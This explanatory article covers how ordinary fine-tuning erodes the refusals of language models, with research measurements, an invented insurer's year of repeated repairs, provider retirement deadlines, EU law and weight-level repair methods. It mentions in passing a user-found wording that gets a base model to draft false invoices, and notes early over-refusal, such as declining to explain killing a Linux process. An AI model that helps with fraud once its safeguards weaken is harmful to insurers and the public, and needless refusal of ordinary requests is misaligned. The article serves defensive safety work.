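# Safety patches for fine-tuned AI models: testing, release, rollback and upkeep

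## Why customized models need repeated safety repair

A safety patch for a fine-tuned language model is a change made after fine-tuning to restore or improve the model's safety behaviour without repeating the developer's full safety training. A developer such as Meta, Google or OpenAI trains a general model and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. A customer such as a hospital, bank or telephone company then trains that model further on its own material, which can weaken the refusals even when the material is harmless. Customers and developers both keep changing their models, so one repair is rarely enough.

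### From base model to customized model

A language model is a function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are arranged in layers of matrices, and even a modest model has several billion of them. Training on examples adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired continuation more probable. No single weight has a readable meaning such as "do not help forge documents".

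Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text, which gives it language and knowledge, including knowledge of harmful things. They then train it to behave safely. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on requests paired with example answers, and the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists RLHF among the typical methods, together with direct preference optimization, which learns from such comparisons without a separate scoring model. Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*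 (2025) describes early models that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is the ordinary way to stop a program.

The released, safety-trained model is the base model from which a customer starts. (Researchers also use the term for the raw model before any safety training.) Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples. Each example has a standing instruction *s*, a user's message *u* and a desired answer *a*, and the procedure looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes

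−Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ),

which is to say, the change that makes the desired answers as probable as possible. Nothing in this formula refers to refusals. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the training neither rewards the model for continuing to refuse them nor penalizes it for stopping.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. The customer trains only *B* and *A* and stores them in a small file called a LoRA adapter. In Paramkusham (2026), *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, the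 adapters came to between 0.24% and 0.41% of the models' parameters.

Larkfield Mutual is an invented insurer that sells home and car policies. In January it trains a LoRA adapter on 8,000 old conversations between its claims staff and policyholders. The resulting claims assistant uses the policy wording correctly, requests the right photographs and writes in the company's tone. None of the conversations is harmful, and nobody at Larkfield meant to change which requests the model refuses.

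### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The usual test is to send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the share it carries out. This is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate even when the test involves no attack.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first well-known measurements of this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Then they fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, for a single pass through the data. On Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly did slightly less damage. Fraud was among the categories where safety consistently declined more, which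 might matter to an insurer.

Later studies were closer to what companies do with their models. *SafeCOMM* (2025) used telecommunications material. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained LoRA adapters for programming, German news summaries and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. Paramkusham chose healthcare, law and finance. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to Alpaca and varied the amount of data and the method. The table gives some of the harmful compliance rates before and after fine-tuning. The papers use different request lists and graders, so only comparisons within a row are sound.

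| Base model | Fine-tuning | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Telecommunications data | 5.0% | 36.7% | *SafeCOMM* |
| Llama-3-8B | Programming, LoRA | 5.8% | 30.4% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Llama-3-8B | Science questions, LoRA | 5.8% | 10.4% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Mistral-7B | Science questions, LoRA | 52.1% | 65.4% | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado |
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare, LoRA | 1.5% | 11.8% | Paramkusham |
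| Gemma-2 2B | Law, LoRA | 1.5% | 2.2% | Paramkusham |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | Guo, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | Guo, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% | Guo, Chen and colleagues |

Although 75.4% is the most dramatic figure, the LoRA run on 5,000 examples is probably more worrying. The run that produced the 75.4% also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a customer would likely notice that the model had become much worse at everything. The LoRA run lowered the MMLU score by only about three points, so a company that checked only the new model's competence would have seen nothing wrong.

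Training on school arithmetic problems can also make a model less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama-2 and Mistral models complied with harmful requests more often after training on arithmetic, sentiment classification or code. Most of these models are small by current standards, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports more harmful answers from Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights after LoRA training on the Dolly dataset. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models of 2026.

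Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safety only slightly, or not at all. In the two models that had refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, Paramkusham found that compliance rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across all his domains, and by 10.3 points at worst. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a medical version of Llama-2 that still refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, although adversarially worded ones succeeded 31% of the time. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface and found that it became less harmful. They inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service since GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders cannot see what those safeguards are or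 tell whether they would work with other data.

In medical models, the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the particular recipe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety measure. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their bases and found one family, UltraMedical, consistently safer and three others (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe. Fine-tuning tends to erode safety, but because the effect varies, a customer cannot infer its own model's result from someone else's.

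A single careless measurement can also be badly wrong. An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training had raised Llama 3.2 1B's harmful compliance rate to 70%, but the true figure was about 10%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the tuned model had begun to write with curly ones.

### Why refusals give way

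One explanation is that safety depends on a few directions in the weights. A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. Only a few directions of movement affect refusals much. To find them, researchers take a harmful request with its proper refusal, compute the gradient *g* (how fast the log-probability of the refusal changes as each weight changes), and average the matrix *gg*ᵀ over many requests. This average estimates the Fisher information matrix, whose leading eigenvectors are the most sensitive directions. When Guo, Chen and colleagues did this, the strongest direction in each block of weights accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, against 27% for science questions. After training on 100 ordinary examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer had risen 11-fold for refusals and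 hardly at all for science questions.

Those are correlations. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a more direct test in *SafeAnchor*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and scored its safety from 0 to 100 by combining refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The score was 43.6 after ordinary LoRA training and 79.6 when they barred the training from moving along the handful of sensitive directions. That is strong evidence that these directions matter, but it doesn't explain why training on a set of mathematics problems would push the model along them at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory. At the start, training on an unrelated task has almost no component along the sensitive directions, which makes it look safe, but the path of training curves as it proceeds and can bend into them.

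A simpler version of the idea, checking a model's refusal direction instead of running behavioural tests, has worked less well. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two retrained versions of Mistral-7B. The one whose refusal direction had barely moved (a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original) complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, while the one whose direction had moved further (0.718) complied with 1.0%.

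Another explanation is that safety training may mainly change the first words of an answer. A model writes each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. If so, fine-tuning on thousands of direct, helpful answers could undo the safety training just by changing those openings back. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this on models that had received extra safety training and then lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They made each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another that had seen far fewer safety examples. The opening therefore accounts for much of the lost safety, but not all of it, especially in the second model.

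The oldest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills when they learn new ones without practising the old. Refusing might be one of those skills. Fraser and colleagues found support for this in an experiment that kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human answers with the model's own, so that training taught it almost nothing new. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the human answers. New content therefore seems to do more damage than the process of fine-tuning itself.

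Benign fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it, but the model can still recognize the request. According to *DataShield* (2026), the fine-tuned model's internal activity still separates harmful from harmless requests, and the model has only become more inclined to comply. Safety also returns too quickly for the model to be relearning it from nothing. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 undid the effect of 5,000.

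Customers can remove the examples that conflict with safety from their data, but this helps only somewhat, and the model still needs repair. Guo, Chen and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that, judging by their gradients, conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance still reached 53% or 67%, depending on the selection method, compared with 76% for 100 random examples.

### A year at an insurer

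Larkfield, a fictional company with invented figures, tests its claims assistant in late January. The assistant carries out 15% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the base model. Most of the new failures involve fraud, such as writing a description of water damage that never happened. In February an engineer applies a safety patch that adjusts the weights, and the rate drops to 5%.

In May, after a season of storms, Larkfield adds 3,000 conversations about flood and roof claims and tunes the model again, and the rate climbs to 17%. Repeated tuning of this kind is the best-documented reason for repeated repair. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tuned each model on their three tasks in all six possible orders, and every order left Llama and Mistral with more harmful compliance than the base model had. The average rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B.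 It rose less for Google's Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Three successive rounds of tuning on programming data also eroded safety, so the tasks don't have to differ. In the SafeAnchor experiments, the safety score fell at every step, from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

The two papers disagree about whether the order of fine-tuning tasks matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that it made little difference. In the other study, Llama-3-8B's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, with the worst results when science questions came last. Some steps even lowered the rate, so Larkfield could not have predicted its 17% from its 15%.

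The evidence suggests that a safety patch applied in February would not protect a model that is fine-tuned again in May, at least with full fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B additional safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test, then fine-tuned it on the usual 100 Alpaca examples. After full fine-tuning, compliance rose to 85.7% in a model given 256 additional safety examples and to 59.6% in one given about 10,000. With LoRA, the same two models reached 24.5% and 11.0%, both worse than the 2.4% of the model without extra safety training. The extra training did not make Qwen2.5-7B worse under LoRA, so that result may be specific to one model. Still, repaired refusals appear to withstand later fine-tuning no better than the original ones.

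In August, users discover a way of wording requests that gets the base model to draft false repair invoices, and the developer corrects the current version. Such corrections are routine; Qi and colleagues described developers as continually patching their models against newly found tricks. But Larkfield's assistant was built from the January version, so it still has the flaw.

In October the finance department notices that goodwill payments have nearly doubled. The assistant has learned to give way from years of courteous correspondence. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports a similar change. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, the sort of data that a team building a sales or fundraising assistant would use, then had it play a game in which one side holds money and the other asks for it. By the second turn, the tuned model had conceded $49.71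 on average, compared with $3.50 for its base model. No request in the game was forbidden, so testing with a list of harmful requests would not have revealed the change. Larkfield needs another patch and a new test to go with it.

Then, in November, the developer releases a successor and announces a retirement date for the old base model. Larkfield's adapter is a set of corrections to the old model's weights. Applying it to the new weights would have unknown effects, and it won't fit if the new matrices have different dimensions. The company trains a new adapter on its stored conversations and restarts testing from the beginning. Its old results are a poor guide because base models respond differently to the same fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on identical healthcare data, Paramkusham saw harmful compliance rise by 10.3 points in Gemma-2 2B and by 4.8 points in Llama 3.2 1B.

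### Patches in software and patches in models

Software companies have done this kind of upkeep for decades, and their terms are useful here. A patch is a change to a released program that corrects a fault or closes a security hole. A regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. If February's patch had made the assistant refuse to discuss burglary claims because burglary is a crime, that would have been a regression. Adoption lag is the time between a patch's release and its installation. Larkfield's lag began in August, when a correction for the invoice flaw became available to it, and lasted while its engineers were busy with other things. Rollback means returning to the version in use before an update.

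A patch to a model's weights differs from a code patch mainly in what it changes. A code patch changes specific lines, so an engineer can compare the old and new versions, explain why the fault occurred, and usually show that the same input will no longer trigger it. A weight patch changes a great many numbers by small amounts, which shifts the probabilities of the model's responses. Larkfield's engineer can report that harmful compliance fell from 15% to 5%, but cannot identify which weights made the assistant help with fraud, or promise that it won't comply with a given harmful request.

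Randomness affects both how a model answers and how its training turns out. A model that picks its words with some randomness may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, and Fraser and colleagues print an example. Training also varies, for instance with the order of the examples. When the same team repeated one fine-tuning run five times and changed only the random seed, the share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The results of attempts at protection can vary far more. Paramkusham mixed safety text into the financial training data for Gemma-2 2B, and three runs of the same recipe produced harmful compliance rates of 2%, 15% and 70%. A software publisher can send the same tested patch to every customer and expect much the same result, but a recipe for repairing a model can give different results each time, so whoever applies it has to measure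 the resulting model.

Rollback carries over more easily because a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or an adapter is a file. Larkfield can put the January file back into service within minutes if its base model is still available.

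## Who can patch a customized model, and for how long

An adapter works only with its own base model, so whoever controls the base model also decides how a customer can repair its customized version, and for how long. Some customers tune and run a model on the developer's service, such as OpenAI's. Others use a cloud company that hosts models from several developers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's GPT models and Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Meta's Llama. Customers can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on computers they own or rent.

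### Three hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | Who can test on the customer's data | Who can force an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tunes and hosts the model | The developer, using examples the customer supplies | Mainly the customer, by sending requests | The developer, by retiring the base model |
| A cloud company hosts another developer's model | The cloud company, using examples the customer supplies | Mainly the customer, by sending requests | The cloud company or the developer, by retiring the base model |
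| The customer holds the weights | The customer | The customer, who can also examine the model's internal activity | Nobody |

Customers of a hosted service never handle the weights. To tune Google's Gemini, for example, a customer uploads examples, Google runs the training, and the customer receives a model name and an address for sending it requests. Google Cloud offers training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the customer supplies up to 16 scoring functions and the training favours answers that score well. A customer could use any of these for a safety patch, for instance by supplying refusals as the example answers. The repair can also start from the customized model. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes how to resume training from a tuned model or a saved checkpoint, and AWS has allowed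 further training of customized models since October 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. (Bedrock is AWS's service for hosted models.)

These customers can generally repair the weights only by training the model further. Patches that add or subtract whole sets of weights require the weight files, and so do tests that examine gradients or internal activity. Customers can still measure harmful compliance and over-refusal by sending requests and reading the answers. The provider could run the same general tests, but it doesn't know what the customer's users ask or what a good answer would be. A provider testing the claims assistant at Larkfield, the invented insurer, might have caught the assistant helping with fraud, but it could hardly have noticed that goodwill payments had doubled.

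A developer's correction to its base model doesn't automatically reach customized versions. Microsoft doesn't change a model's weights after the preview stage, and its security patches to the surrounding software don't affect the model's answers. Microsoft therefore releases a corrected base model as a new version, which the customer has to tune and test again.

Microsoft can automatically move customers of unmodified models to a successor. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it switched standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can set a deployment to upgrade sooner, or block the upgrade and let the deployment stop working. A customized model has no ready-made successor, so requests to it return errors after its own retirement date. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model with security or compliance problems on shorter notice.

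Customers who hold the weights face none of these deadlines, even if they rent the hardware. *End-to-end guide*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, covers tuning the open-weight Gemma 4 and running the result on Google's cloud. But hosted copies of open-weight models do expire. In June 2026 Microsoft listed 13 June as its retirement date for Llama 3.1 8B, and AWS will withdraw the same model on 30 March 2027. A company that downloaded Llama 3.1 8B can keep running it after both dates, but will have to make any repairs itself.

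### When training ends and when the model stops

A hosted customized model has a deadline for further training and often a later deadline for use. Between them, the model still answers users, but the customer can no longer repair its weights.

| Service and base model | New training ends | Customized model stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2027 or later, for existing customers | 14 October 2027 |
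| AWS, Llama 3.3 70B | 30 September 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Customer's own copy of Llama 3.3 70B | No deadline | No deadline |

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, on which customers start training jobs themselves. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from everyone else. OpenAI called this "winding down" the platform in an email that a customer quoted on its forum, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

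OpenAI's tuned models will run until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will be on 14 January. A customer that finds a safety fault in its tuned GPT-4.1 on 7 January won't be able to retrain it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers won't be able to start tuning jobs for that model on the self-serve platform either.

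The same GPT-4.1 lasts nine months longer at Microsoft. Microsoft's June schedule retires the base model on 14 October 2026 but keeps customized versions running for another year. When Microsoft first offered such an extension, for GPT-4o, it acknowledged that not every customer could retrain and evaluate a replacement in the few months remaining.

These dates change, sometimes in the customer's favour. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for customized GPT-4o deployments. By May, Microsoft had moved it to 1 October 2027. Microsoft also promised in the February post that training would continue until at least 31 September, but September has only 30 days.

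AWS stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs for a model on the day it enters its Legacy period, the notice period before retirement. AWS's *Announcing on-demand deployment for custom Meta Llama models in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced pay-per-use hosting for customized Llama 3.3 models in September 2025. About a year later, on 30 September 2026, Llama 3.3 70B entered its Legacy period, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Customers can still run and deploy the versions they have already tuned, but a customer who finds a fault after that date has to work around it without changing the weights or move to another model. Llama's weights are public, though, so a customer that kept its training data could tune the same base model elsewhere.

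AWS may also cut off existing customers' access to a Legacy model after 15 days without activity. If a company moves to a new base model and keeps the old one idle for rollback, the old one may be unavailable when the company needs it.

Google's customers have had trouble finding a successor they could tune. In March 2026 Google Cloud listed 17 June as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a thread on Google's forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a tuned 2.5 Pro in production asked how to migrate when no Gemini 3 model supported fine-tuning. By May Google had postponed the retirement to 16 October at the earliest. Fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The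 two announcements named only Flash and Flash-Lite models, so customers with a tuned Pro model still had no direct replacement among them.

Even a tunable successor may lack something the customer needs. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer who ran large batches of requests through a tuned model found that Google did not support batch processing for tuned Gemini 3 models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another customer had to keep processing in Canada, where Google then offered no Gemini 3 model. (It added Gemini 3.8 Flash there on 9 November.) Google had also emailed this second customer that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" on 20 October, but the documentation appeared to give 16 October.

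Google publishes no separate retirement schedule for tuned models, but the evidence suggests that they expire with their base models. In a 2025 email, quoted by a customer in *Vertex*, Google announced the end of Gemini 1.0 Pro "including all fine-tuned versions". In the forum thread *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal asked about a tuned model that displayed its base model's retirement date as its own, and was told only that the model remained supported for now. Google's simpler service for developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, which directs customers to the cloud platform.

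### Promised and actual notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but three for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which many customers had tuned. OpenAI announced their retirement on 14 October 2026 and gave no reason in its list for the shorter notice.

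For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises a Legacy period of at least six months. Most entries in its schedule meet that, and the exceptions are regional. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had six months in AWS's main regions, from 10 March to 10 September 2026, but only 34 days in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, from 10 October to 13 November. AWS's *Model lifecycle* now gives most models launched on or after 7 September six months' notice and the others 45 days, and each model's documentation states which applies. On AWS, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including their exception for safety and compliance.

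When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, and emails customers at least 60 days before that date. The 18-month period may be becoming less common. In the June schedule, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have about 18 months between version date and retirement, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have about 12. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers migrate. That may be enough time for a customer with an unmodified model, but a customer with a customized one also has to retrain, rerun all its safety tests and probably patch the result, so it should begin before Microsoft names the replacement.

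### The record an operator needs

A company can meet these deadlines, or roll back a bad patch, only if it knows exactly what it is running. The table shows the record Larkfield might keep for its claims assistant.

| Entry | Larkfield's record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, source, and the dates when training and service end | The adapter fits no other version |
| Tuning data | 8,000 conversations from January and 3,000 from May, stored as separate sets | Larkfield needs them to train an adapter for the next base model |
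| Adapter | One file for each round of tuning, with the training settings | Rollback requires the earlier file |
| Patches | February's patch, its repair strength, and the adapter it changed | Later tuning may have undone the patch |
| Test results | Harmful compliance of 15% in January, 5% in February and 17% in May, with the requests, answers and grading method | Rates from different requests or graders are not comparable |
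| Owner | A named employee and a deputy | Somebody has to read the retirement notices and decide whether to withdraw the model |

A model's name alone may not identify the version that needs the patch. Google offers aliases that point to its latest stable model, so an alias in the record could refer to a different base model a year later. Continuous tuning on Google's service creates a new version under the same parent model by default. A request to tune "the claims assistant" without a version number starts from the current default version, so an engineer who meant to repair May's model could easily train January's. Larkfield should record the version and checkpoint numbers. If it manages its own encryption key, it should record that too, because Google requires the same key for any further training of that model.

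A company should keep its test set in its own storage. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to Promptfoo, a separate testing program. Customers that kept their tests only in OpenAI's tool had to move them just as they were replacing the models. If a company also saves the model's answers, it can correct a grading error, like the one with curly apostrophes that inflated Paramkusham's result, without running the model again.

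The training data is the most valuable item in the record because it is the only part that carries over directly to a new base model. It is also the hardest to keep. Larkfield's data is conversations with policyholders, who may be entitled to have them deleted, so the company needs to know which conversations went into which adapter.

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS all let a program look up a model's status or retirement date, so the company can automate this check. Microsoft sends its warnings to the subscription owner, who may work in purchasing and not know that the claims department depends on the model.

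### Tracing a flaw from a base model to its descendants

A company that downloads a model customized by somebody else must also find out where it came from. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, uploaders can name the parent model on the model card, which is the model's documentation page. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the site and used this information to build family trees. Model cards tended to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences often became more permissive than the parent's terms allowed, so uploaders evidently did not pass on even the legal conditions reliably.

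In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards. Uploaders filled in the training section most consistently, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among those they most often left empty. A company is therefore more likely to learn from a typical card how the model was trained than whether anyone tested its refusals after tuning.

Poor records of which base model a customized model came from matter most when someone discovers a flaw in the base model. In software, a public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number, and a company can compare the catalogue with a list of the components it uses. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that flaw reporting is far less developed for general-purpose AI. It recommended standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who submit them,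 and a way to send each report to every company it might affect. This distribution would help customers most, since a trick that works on a base model may well work on the versions made from it.

The retirement policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS include no comparable duty to warn. They commit the companies to telling customers when a model is going away, but not when someone discovers a new way around its refusals. Larkfield might therefore learn of the false-invoice trick from a news story or its own fraud department. It can then check its record for the base version and test its adapter against the trick. It shouldn't assume that the adapter has the flaw or lacks it, because fine-tuning changes refusals unpredictably.

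### What EU law asks of whoever modifies a model

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since August 2025, including documenting the model and informing the companies that build on it. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on such duties only if it changes the model substantially. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the indicative threshold is one-third of the computation used to train the original. A company that exceeds the threshold becomes a provider, though according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) its duties cover only the modification. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same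 model's lifecycle.

A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute. Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near either. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose Larkfield's model has 8 billion weights, its 8,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens, and training passes through them three times. The total is

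6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

while the lower substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10²². Larkfield would have to do nearly 29,000 times as much training to reach it. A safety patch made by further training would normally use even less computation than the original tuning.

The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues broke down Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples, which took a tiny fraction of the threshold computation. Because the underlying test also refers to systemic risk, a regulator could perhaps argue that even a small modification is significant if it removes a powerful model's safeguards. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and most customers will reasonably conclude that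 these rules don't require them to retest or repair a tuned model. They may still have other duties because of how they use the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, comes closer to a duty to patch. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and any remote processing the product needs to work. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Under the regulation's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

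Whether this applies to a customized model depends on how the company supplies it. A claims assistant that policyholders use only through Larkfield's website is probably a service and falls outside the regulation. If Larkfield built the assistant into a phone app that couldn't function without it, the model would probably count as part of the product. The regulation also concerns weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A weakness that lets someone trick the assistant into revealing another customer's claim would qualify, but a greater willingness to draft a false invoice might not.

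Where the duty applies, it lasts much longer than support for the hosted models. Microsoft supports a base model for 12 to 18 months and a customized version for perhaps a year more. A manufacturer with a five-year duty would have to either hold the weights itself or move its product to a new base model at least once, and probably more often, retraining and retesting the customized model each time.

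## Repairing the weights of a customized model

A company that holds the weights of its customized model can change them directly, and most published repair methods require this access. They start from the finished model and try to restore its refusals while keeping what the customer's training added. Some use only arithmetic on the weight files and take seconds, while others train the model briefly. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with 26 tools, counting variants, for patching a finished model by arithmetic. In November, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presented another patch that needs no training.

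Repair methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change. Changing every weight is simple but disturbs weights that the customer's task depends on. Changing only a few layers or neurons disturbs less, but it works only if the engineer has found the right ones to change.

### Adding a safety vector

The simplest method, RESTA, treats safety as a direction in which the weights can move. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, took the released, safety-trained model and deliberately spoiled a copy by training it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting the spoiled copy's weights from the original's gives the safety vector. The engineer then adds some multiple of that vector to the customized model:

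deployed weights = base weights + customer's change + repair strength × safety vector.

Subtracting the weights of a harmful copy from those of the original model should leave a difference that mostly concerns safety, because the copy is still helpful. Subtracting the raw model, from before any safety training, would be easier and would avoid making a harmful copy, but that difference also contains much of what the model learned about being helpful.

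For example, an imaginary model with three weights has values of 0.80, −0.30 and 0.50 in the base version and 0.80, −0.70 and 0.40 in the spoiled copy.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Customer's change | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Customized model | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| Safety vector | 0 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Patched, strength 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
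| Patched, strength 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.64 |

At a strength of 0.5, the patch exactly cancels the customer's change to weight B, which had moved in the unsafe direction. It also shifts weight C away from the value set by the customer's training, which may make the model slightly worse at its task. At a strength of 1.0, the patch pushes weight B past its original value, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. In a real model with billions of weights, nobody can tell which changes serve the task and which damage safety, so the engineer has to find a good strength by testing.

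Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned separately on code, mathematics, and general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi. They made one safety vector for the LoRA models and another for the fully fine-tuned ones, and used a strength of 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 550 harmful questions. Average harmful compliance fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% for full fine-tuning. The base model's rate was 2.2%.

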